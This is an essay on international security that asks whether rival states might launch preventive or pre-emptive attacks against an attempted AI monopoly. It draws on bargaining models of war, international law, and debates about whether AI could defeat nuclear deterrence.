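# Would states go to war over AI? How rivals might respond to an attempted AI monopoly

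## What an attempt at an AI monopoly would be

A state would have an AI monopoly if it, or a bloc it leads, controlled artificial intelligence far more capable than any rival's. No state has one today. American companies build the strongest AI models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Researchers in international security have begun to ask what would happen if that gap looked about to become very large, and whether the state that was behind might use force.

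Suppose a country's intelligence services report that a rival is months away from AI that no one else will be able to match, and that the rival might then be able to disarm the country or dictate terms to it. The reports may be wrong, and the rival's government insists that it only wants to be secure. If the country's leaders wait, they may find that they worried over nothing or that it is too late to do anything. Before they choose, they need to know whether the rival just happens to be ahead or is trying to shut everyone else out.

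### The technology and who has it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also requires that an AGI be able to improve itself, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

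Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, is the main reason to think that a small lead might not stay small. If each model speeds up the building of its successor, the developer who starts first can pull away from a follower only a few months behind. Part of this is already happening. Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Mueller, writing a year earlier, did not expect AGI before the 2030s. That may now look slow, but faster research does less to undercut his other assumption, that economies and armies would need more than a few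 years to absorb AGI.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder defeat or dictate to every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in most contests but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to fear them. Only a strategic monopoly is decisive in this sense. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it would require superintelligence to bring a very fast or sudden leap in military capability and to undermine nuclear deterrents. If the gains came gradually, other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity. If AGI spread through the economy as earlier technologies did, the country that used it best might gain the most, and that need not be the country that invented it.

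The few firms at the frontier include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance in China. The American lead is larger in hardware than in models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, credits the lead in computing power to a supply chain that runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter controls on them, so it is not a neutral source. Yet the paper concedes that Chinese labs "are not far behind" on models. It puts the American lead there at several months or more, and argues that Chinese firms have stayed this close partly by smuggling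 chips or renting them in data centres abroad.

### Intent, exclusivity, size and durability

A monopoly attempt is a deliberate effort to gain or keep an AI monopoly. Its four elements are intent, exclusivity, the size of the lead it seeks and how long that lead would last.

Intent here means that a state's leaders are aiming at sole control, whatever their reasons. In Katzke and Futerman's model, even states that care above all about survival will race for superintelligence if they believe that others are racing. A government can therefore attempt a monopoly purely out of fear, which makes it hard to tell aggressors from defenders by their motives.

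A lead is exclusive if rivals cannot build, buy or copy anything comparable. Leads are currently least protected against copying. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of collecting the outputs of American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts and training their own systems on those outputs, a practice known as distillation.

The size of a lead is harder to pin down, because people usually state it in months. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's September essay, argues that a lead matters only if it gives one country a concrete new power over another. The ability to break into a rival's weapons systems, with the rival unable to detect the attack or recover from it, would be a serious lead in a way that a higher place on a leaderboard would not, especially if that place was lost with the next release. A six-month lead might also matter little at the ordinary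 pace of progress but a great deal if AI research is automated.

The definition should also include durability, because a rival can often live with an overwhelming advantage that lasts a few weeks, or with a lasting one that is slight. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever gets to AGI first will have an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. An attempt can also aim to keep a monopoly, so the leader may be the one who attacks. Mueller points out that a state that already had AGI might strike at the states behind it to preserve its position.

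Several things that look like a monopoly attempt don't meet this definition. A market lead depends on sales and quality, and the leader is usually willing to sell to foreigners. A military lead, in autonomous drones for example, may be exclusive and even lasting, but it leaves rivals with other ways to defend themselves. A defensive programme aims to prevent anyone else from dominating, which a state can achieve by staying level with its rivals. This last distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a defensive programme needs the same chips and researchers as a bid for sole control and can turn into one without any visible change.

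### Four test cases

A private firm can lead in AI without anyone attempting a monopoly. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic later quoted a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The lead was real, but it was not a monopoly attempt, because no state was using the model to seek sole control and the lead did not look durable. By July, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI was quickly catching up. Private ownership still reassures rivals less than one might expect, because a government that can decide which foreigners may use a company's best model can turn a market lead into a national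 one fairly quickly. The US government had placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it lifted them only after the company added safeguards.

A secret national project comes closest to the definition. Americans have proposed national projects publicly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a heavily secured effort with controls similar to the nuclear chain of command. Such a project is a monopoly attempt if its leaders want to exclude rivals rather than match them. Secrecy does not reveal which they want, because a government with purely defensive aims would also hide its work to prevent theft of the finished model, which would hold most of the project's value. Katzke and Futerman doubt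 that anyone could conceal a project this large. If they are right, a rival would probably know that the project exists but not what it is for.

Export controls meant to hold a rival back limit the rival's capability without improving one's own, and they are explicitly intended to widen a gap. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. But a state may restrict chips just to keep a general technological edge, which is how Katzke and Futerman described the dominant American view at the end of 2024. Controls that leave the rival a few months behind do not amount to a monopoly attempt, though the same controls could later become part of one. Anthropic argues that as AI takes over AI research, an advantage in computing power will compound into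 better algorithms and then into a durable lead. On that view, a chip ban that set China back a few months in 2024 could set it back much further once the research is automated.

Public calls for democracies to lead in AI are only words, often from speakers who command no army, but they can be quite specific. In *2028*, Anthropic urges the United States and its allies to "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and describes a favourable future in which China gains the capabilities of America's 2028 models only in 2029 or 2030. The company also says that it hopes for peaceful relations and that the competition has no finish line. This is not a monopoly attempt, since no government has adopted it as a plan and the exclusion it describes is temporary. A foreign analyst would still take note of it, along with the export controls and any rumour of a secret project.

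### What a rival can see

Observers can't tell the purpose of any of these acts just by seeing it, and this problem is worse for AI than for most military technology. In their chapter of the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so deeply integrated, and often so similar, that telling them apart would mean prying into a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, expect superintelligence to come from a distinctive project separate from the ordinary economy. Events since then have gone against them, as the self-improvement that Amodei describes is under way inside companies that sell chatbots and coding tools to the public.

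There is also no agreed sign that an attempt has begun. In the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mueller doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold. Leaders will act on their beliefs regardless, and he thinks those beliefs matter more for stability than the actual state of the technology. Some beliefs can make conflict less likely. He suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control what an American company had built.

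### The case for a decisive lead, and how it sounds abroad

Some of the evidence a rival would weigh comes from people who argue openly for a lead in AI. The best-known early statement is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner reasoned that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then give as great a military advantage as the American-led coalition's technology gave it in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 292 people and killed tens of thousands of Iraqis. If AI improved itself fast enough, a lead of months might be enough. He thought the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, but his main historical example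 cannot support that claim, because Iraq had none.

His other argument was about safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months at a dangerous moment to make sure its systems were safe. A two-month lead would be too short for that. He dismissed a treaty as fanciful because either side could break out of it too easily. Instead, he wanted America to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, as it had done with nuclear non-proliferation. His proposal very nearly fits the four-part definition of a monopoly attempt. He specifies who should and should not have the technology, and he relies on American military power to keep things that way.

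*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such writing helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe. The objection has some merit, but a single essay does not determine policy. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's later check of the forecasts, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where Aschenbrenner had expected a security response and commercial deals and looser export controls came instead. A Chinese official who read the essay as a plan would have been misled about much of what followed.

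Amodei's position is harder to classify. In 2024 he wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which Katzke and Futerman cite as giving China and Russia clear reason to worry. In early 2026 he advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. But his September essay is mainly a plea to slow down. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also wants to keep the American lead. In Bauschard's summary, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects that overtook them could "militarily dominate democracies".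 Amodei also asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, as Stan (2026) noted in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Amodei values the lead mostly because it gives time to work on safety, which makes his plan closer to a defensive programme than anything in Aschenbrenner. But if a lead would let China dominate democracies, as he fears, it should also let America dominate China, and a planner in Beijing has no reason to assume that Americans would refrain. Bauschard writes that if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, China could see "a closing window", a last chance to act before the gap became permanent.

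China first responded to the essay with public criticism. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-backed *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Such criticism falls far short of a decision to attack, and the American and Chinese presidents were due to meet ten days later, with AI governance a likely topic. But if a proposal for American companies to slow down can seem hostile, a secret project would seem much more so. A government that concluded it was facing a monopoly attempt could accept it, try to catch up, bargain, impose sanctions, sabotage the project or strike it.

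## Why a declining state may attack a rising one

Attacking the project is the hardest of these responses to explain. War destroys things that both sides value, so both states would do better to agree at the start to whatever terms the war would end on. A government that fears a rival's growth could ask for concessions while the rival is still weak, and the rival would have good reason to grant them. Political scientists who study war as bargaining try to explain what stops the two states from making that deal.

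### Why a deal should exist

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon imagines two players who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them, and any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight would. Players can also gain from a deal when the odds are uneven. A player who was sure to win would hold out for $80, and the other would do better to give up the $80 than to fight and lose.

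Without a world government, nothing prevents states from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they would choose something so wasteful. It also isn't enough to say that a state expects to gain more from war than it loses, since it could usually gain even more from a settlement.

Fearon thinks two explanations for war are sound. The first is that states may know things about their own strength or resolve that they cannot credibly reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it believed Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it struck at once, but Japan could hardly prove this to Russia without revealing how it planned to fight. The second is the commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise now not to exploit its strength.

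Fearon also allowed that some prizes, such as a throne, might be impossible to divide. Robert Powell answers in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that two states could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds as a war would give them, and settle the matter without fighting. But the loser could refuse to honour the draw. So even when only one state can hold the prize, as with a monopoly, the obstacle to a peaceful settlement is that neither state can trust the other to keep its promise.

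Powell also doubts that secrecy and bluff can explain some of the most important wars. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, but it moved closer to war as it became more certain. Better information would not have produced a deal. Days before the fighting began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East.

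### When a promise is not enough

To see how a coming shift in power can rule out every deal, suppose that two states divide a good, such as territory, trade or political influence, that is worth 1 in each period, indefinitely. If the declining state fought a final war today, it would win with probability p, and the winner would keep the whole good from then on. From the next period, its chance of winning drops to p − D, where D is the size of the shift. War would also do it one-time damage worth c. Each period counts for a fraction d of the one before it, so keeping the whole good forever is worth 1/(1 − d) today.

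Fighting now is worth

p/(1 − d) − c.

If the state waits, the rising state can hand over the entire good this period, which is worth 1, but it cannot hand over more than everything. From the next period it has no reason to give the declining state more than the minimum that keeps it from fighting, and that minimum has fallen with its chances of winning. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d[(p − D)/(1 − d) − c].

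Fighting now is the better choice when the first expression is larger than the second, which simplifies to

dD/(1 − d) > (1 − p) + (1 − d)c.

The left side is the present value of everything the declining state will lose from the shift. On the right, 1 − p is how much more the state would get from a total concession today than its expected share from fighting. If the state waits, the rival will later take advantage of its reluctance to fight. Waiting therefore doesn't avoid the whole cost of war, which is why that cost appears only as (1 − d)c. Fearon reaches the same condition in different notation.

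Besides satisfying the inequality, war now must be worth more than 1, the amount the rival could hand over immediately. This is because the rival can later take the whole good but no more, so peace never leaves the declining state with less than nothing. With even odds today (p = 0.5) and d = 0.9, the stream is worth 10 and the results are as follows.

| Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Shift (D) above which the state fights |
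|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about 0.07 |
| 3 | 2 | about 0.09 |
| 5 | 0 | none |
| 50 | −45 | none |

At c = 5, the inequality alone would require a shift of more than about 0.11. But fighting is then worth nothing, and the state would do better to take what it can get this period and lose everything afterwards. At these odds, no shift justifies a war that costs 4 or more, which is 40% of everything at stake. At c = 50, the inequality fails even without the safeguard, because it would require a shift of more than 0.61 and the state has only 0.5 to lose.

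c measures the cost of war relative to the value of what the states are fighting over, so the same destruction means a smaller c if leaders believe their country's independence is at stake than if they are worried about market share. Much of the disagreement about whether anyone would fight over AI is about how large c and D are.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. With c = 1, a total shift of 0.2 is about three times the threshold if it arrives all at once. If the same shift is spread evenly over four periods, it does not lead to war, because the rising state can keep the peace by handing over 85% of the good in the first period and somewhat less in each later one. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift within a single period is larger than the surplus, which is what would be left after each side received what it could secure by force. A lead that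 automated AI research widened in months would therefore be more dangerous than one that took a decade to build.

Powell also prefers to assume that war destroys a share of the good itself, so that the loss never becomes negligible, however patient the states are. For very patient states, war then requires a shift larger than the share destroyed divided by the share that survives. If war would destroy a fifth of the good, the shift must exceed 0.25. A state with even odds of winning today would never fight if war would destroy a third or more of the good.

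### Fear of the peace

Fearon argues that a declining state may attack because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power, partly because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Even if Russia had wished to promise restraint, everyone could see that Austria would have to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia was stronger. The problem does not require hidden motives or unusual greed on Russia's part.

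The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to fight now. The rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength. In the classical balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this practice as a way to reduce the incentive for preventive war. This works only if states can reliably transfer the source of power.

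In this model, a "declining" state is one that expects its relative position to worsen, though it may well be the stronger state today. A leader that expects to lose its lead is declining, and so is a laggard that expects to fall further behind. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one.

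The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Jack Levy, a political scientist, was more cautious in his 1987 article *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*. In his account, the motive for preventive war arises when leaders believe that their military position is slipping relative to an adversary's and fear what will follow, whether that is a later war on worse terms or a weaker bargaining position in every future dispute. He argues that this motive is rarely enough to cause a war by itself. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Taylor was counting wars that happened, and many shifts in power pass without one. In Fearon's reading of 1914, which is close to Levy's, German leaders hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of decline mainly made them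 more willing to risk that it would not.

A state might also attack without any shift in power, because deterring a rival indefinitely is too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of indefinitely deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that his government might then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. Powell shows that at least one side will prefer to fight if war would cost less than both sides' defences combined. Eisenhower never acted on the thought, but it suggests that an arms race can look stable for years while one side questions how long it can afford to continue.

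### What the model leaves out

In the model, whoever wins the war takes everything permanently. A real attack on a weapons programme or a laboratory would often only delay the shift in power. If the shift was due next period and a strike postponed it by five periods, then at d = 0.9 the strike would save about 41% of what permanent prevention would save. The attacker may also lose much less in a limited strike than in a war, so a strike can still look worthwhile. But the attacker may have to repeat it against a rival that has since moved its facilities underground and lost any interest in compromise.

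The declining state also knows D exactly, which no real government does. Suppose instead that the rival's project will either leave the declining state with nothing or change nothing, and that the state must decide whether to attack before it knows which. At c = 1, war is the better choice if the chance of losing everything is greater than one in six. At c = 3, the chance has to exceed 44%. A fairly speculative fear is therefore enough to make war the better choice when the expected losses from fighting are small, but leaders need to be much surer of the threat as those losses grow.

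A third state complicates the choice further. Two rivals that fight can leave a bystander stronger than either, and destroying one country's project does not stop a similar project elsewhere. Third states can also help make promises believable by policing an agreement or threatening to punish whoever breaks it. It is hard to say in general whether a third state makes an attack more or less likely.

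The model also treats each state as a single actor. In another part of his article, Powell splits one state into two factions, neither of which can commit itself to sharing power. If winning a war would improve the governing faction's chances of staying in office, that faction may choose to fight even though a settlement would leave the country as a whole better off. This can happen without a shift in power between states, although such a shift would presumably make the choice easier to justify.

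### When the rival's programme is hidden

In Fearon's model, power shifts by itself, as it might through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment. If the declining state can see the investment perfectly, it can threaten war to stop it, so the rising state gains nothing by investing and the two stay at peace. If the investment might go unseen, the rising state is tempted to finish it in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that any programme exists.

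A state can suffer a preventive attack over a secret programme it does not have, because it cannot easily prove that it has none. Openness is only a partial remedy. In Debs and Monteiro's account, it keeps the peace by making the threat of war effective. If war would harm the declining state more than the shift in power it would prevent, the threat is not credible and the rising state can build openly.

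*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, 2016) models how the decision to attack changes over time. One state runs a nuclear programme that may advance or stall, and a rival occasionally glimpses its progress. Unless they reach a deal, the rival waits until success seems imminent before attacking, since an early attack would mean fighting a war to stop a programme that might have made no progress for years. But the programme may succeed sooner than the rival expects, or the rival may attack a programme that was not close to success.

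*A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, a chapter of Coe's thesis written with Bas, uses an earlier version of the model to show how suspicion builds. The rival's programme has to clear two technical hurdles. The observer attacks if it learns that the rival has passed the first, but it may also attack after hearing nothing for long enough. Silence is most alarming when the second hurdle is the hard one. Suppose that the rival has a 30% chance of passing the first hurdle in any period and a 10% chance of passing the second. After ten periods without news, the observer will be about 94% sure that the rival has passed the first hurdle and is stuck at the second. If the chance of passing the second is instead 50%, the observer's suspicion levels off at about 43%, because a rival that had passed the first would probably have a weapon by now. This reasoning requires the observer to be able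 to see the finished weapon, as it usually can with a nuclear test. No comparable event reveals a new AI capability that its owner prefers to conceal.

Bas and Coe also find that measures to slow a programme or monitor it better may encourage it. Delay can have this effect because an observer finds a slow programme easier to tolerate, which makes starting one safer. In later work on non-proliferation, they argue that the two sides can reach a deal only if they would otherwise face a damaging conflict. Deals tend to come early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects one may turn down an early offer and keep building.

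The preceding models largely leave out uncertainty about what the rising state wants. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a 2019 article, models a declining state that does not know whether its interests conflict with its rival's. The declining state can respond with limited containment, short of war. Containment leaves a hostile rival with less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. In the model, this evidence is enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war even when the shift in power is large, and a rational preventive war occurs only when the two sides' goals are known to be incompatible. This is probably the most hopeful result in the theoretical literature, but it assumes that containment stays limited and that the rival does not mistake it for the start of something worse.

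### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attacker strikes because it expects its position to be worse in a year or a decade, even though it is in no immediate danger. A pre-emptive attacker believes that the other side is about to strike, so it strikes first. Politicians often use "pre-emptive" for both, since it sounds more defensive.

Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. States face the same problem when striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. No peaceful division will then hold. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war outright. Europe's leaders believed in 1914 that striking first carried a great advantage, but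 they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. More plausibly, such an advantage leaves less room for a deal when something else has already brought states into a crisis.

According to Powell, pre-emptive and preventive attacks arise from the same mechanism. A state that decides not to strike first gives its rival the chance to do so, which Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. The practical difference is that a pre-emptive attacker can point to troops or missiles being readied as evidence, while a preventive attacker has only a forecast. The prospect of a preventive attack can also lead to a pre-emptive one, since a rising state that expects to be attacked has a reason to strike first.

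International law depends heavily on this difference. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this rules out even a pre-emptive attack, but many governments and lawyers take the word "inherent" to preserve an older customary right to act against an attack that is about to happen.

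The usual test for that right comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying Canadian rebels. British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the force used not be unreasonable or excessive. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the standard in 1842 but maintained that Britain had met it.

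A pre-emptive attack can pass Webster's test, though it remains contested under the Charter. A preventive attack meets neither standard, because a state worried about the balance of power several years from now has time to deliberate and try other means. A high-level panel that reported to the UN Secretary-General in 2004 similarly accepted military action against an imminent attack, but held that a state facing a more distant threat should take its case to the Security Council. Doing so would be of little use against the United States, China or Russia, each of which can veto the Council's resolutions.

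Some governments have tried to stretch the idea of imminence. In its 2002 national security strategy, the United States called for adapting it to the capabilities and aims of modern adversaries, but few other states accepted this reading. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that states judging whether an attack is imminent should consider whether they would have another chance to act effectively. He was writing about armed groups planning attacks. If governments applied the same reasoning to a rival state's technology, the fear of losing their chance to act would itself become an argument for striking, and there would be little difference left between pre-emption and prevention.

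## Whether an AI monopoly could overcome nuclear deterrence

The power a state would gain from an AI monopoly depends mostly on whether nuclear weapons would still protect other states. A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can retaliate after a first strike. While it keeps that capability, an invader risks losing cities, however good its army is. The state's leaders could still fear for their trade, their influence or a disputed border, but they would have much less reason to fear for the state's survival. Hendrycks and colleagues think that superintelligence could remove this protection.

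In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists four gains that enthusiasts expect a state with AGI to make: offensive military and cyber power that no other state can withstand, defences that make it invulnerable even to a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. The first two could defeat a nuclear deterrent directly, by destroying the weapons or stopping them in flight. The other two would leave the deterrent working, so the state would have to find a way around it.

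### What a small arsenal can do

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why states fight, argues in his chapter of the collection that AGI will probably do neither. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, and its population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of America's. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack. Now North Korea can deter an invasion by itself, and the United States, despite its far larger arsenal, has not been able to make it give up its weapons.

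Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or even by using a few nuclear weapons. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on how badly each side wants to win as on their relative strength. Kim Jong Un, for example, would plausibly risk more to stay in power than any foreign government would to remove him. An AI monopoly would make its holder much stronger in a conventional war, but a rival could still raise the risk of nuclear war unless the holder had either a disarming strike against the rival's nuclear forces or a near-perfect defence against them.

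### Finding and destroying the weapons

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, as with missiles in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons had undercut hardening and that better remote sensing had undercut concealment. ("Counterforce" means attacking the enemy's weapons rather than its cities.) AI could push both trends further.

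Submarines are the hardest to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them over the noise of shipping. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who examined AI's effect on deterrence in *Foreign Affairs*, said AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, from instruments that sense how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and from satellites that scan the surface for a wake. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds satellites that measure depth with laser pulses, which could detect a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow it.

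AI might also produce sensors that nobody has thought of. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first patrol, the science would be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected by the time that submarine retired. The tenfold rate is an assumption, and the paper stresses how little anyone has measured AI's effect on science. A state would also have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans, including in waters its rival patrols.

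The rival can respond in the meantime by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China generally keep their submarines close to home, where they can protect them. Fearon passes on a suggestion that states worried about transparent oceans could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. The attacker also has to find every submarine, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

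AI looks better suited to finding missiles on trucks. Governments already collect more satellite images than their analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a rival has plenty of pictures to train AI on. An attacker wouldn't need the exact position of every truck if AI could narrow down where each might be to an area small enough to bombard. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, move at night or under cloud, or drive faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that defences against a country with powerful AI will require comparably powerful AI. That may be true of cyberdefence, but states can use netting and decoys without powerful AI.

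Silos can't move, so their missiles depend on concrete and a quick launch to survive an attack. Pimpale, drawing on Lieber and Press, argues that very accurate warheads could destroy silos with much smaller explosions and little fallout. He thinks this could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken one of the main moral restraints on leaders. Such a strike would still miss any missiles that the defender had launched on warning, before the attacker's warheads landed.

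### Doing everything at once, untested

Fearon's main objection is that the attacker would have to do all this at the same time, and could never rehearse it. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together on the first attempt. Engineers can make a complex air traffic system reliable because it runs every day and they learn from its failures, but a disarming strike would happen only once. AI might produce better simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about the rival's forces that nobody could check against a real attack, so leaders would have no good way to tell whether a forecast was right.

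Even if the forecast is right, a small chance of failing to stop each weapon can add up to a large chance of missing at least one in a large arsenal. Suppose the attacker has the same probability of stopping each weapon and the failures are independent.

| Weapons to stop | Chance of stopping all, at 99% each | Chance of stopping all, at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
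| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | below 0.01% | 37% |

In practice, failures tend to occur together, because a decoy that fools the sensors once will probably fool them again. This makes complete success more likely than the table suggests, but also makes a large part of the arsenal more likely to survive.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises it, results in theoretical computer science imply that no computer, however good, could solve the sensor problems of a disarming strike. The attacker has to work out which of many noisy signals come from the same object, and which objects are real. If a satellite detects ten trucks on each of two passes, there are about 3.6 million ways to match them up, and a third pass raises the number of possible histories to about 13 trillion. Software doesn't have to check each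 one, but with three or more passes no known method is guaranteed to find the best match quickly in every case. The defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys, and no amount of computing can recover information that the sensors never collected.

But a problem that is intractable in general can still have good approximate solutions, and the attacker only needs a method that works for the way the trucks are arranged on the night of the attack. Winter-Levy is also sceptical of a disarming strike, but he isn't sure he would go as far as Geist. Still, the defender chooses where the trucks and decoys go, and an attacker with an approximate solution can't be certain it has found every truck. Geist's argument is therefore a better reason to expect lasting uncertainty about whether a strike would succeed than to rule out success.

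### Disabling nuclear command

An attacker might instead try to stop the rival from giving or receiving the order to fire. America's nuclear command network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect launches, radars, bunkers and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to make such networks more vulnerable, though he finds their likely effect very hard to assess. Amodei worries about attacks on launch-detection satellites and influence operations against the people who run nuclear weapons infrastructure. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over a warning system outright, but thinks AI could find flaws that would let an attacker confuse or delay it. Even a short delay would help an attacker that was striking submarines and launchers at the same time.

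Fearon replies that the effects would probably be temporary. The rival could still retaliate once it had restored its communications, unless the attacker had first destroyed its weapons or overthrown its government. States can also separate their command systems more strictly from outside networks (air-gapping) and encrypt radio messages with random codes that both ends hold on paper. Air gaps can be crossed, as when Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached machines that had no internet connection. But the attacker would have to keep its software hidden inside the network until it was needed, and couldn't test it there without seeming to begin a nuclear attack.

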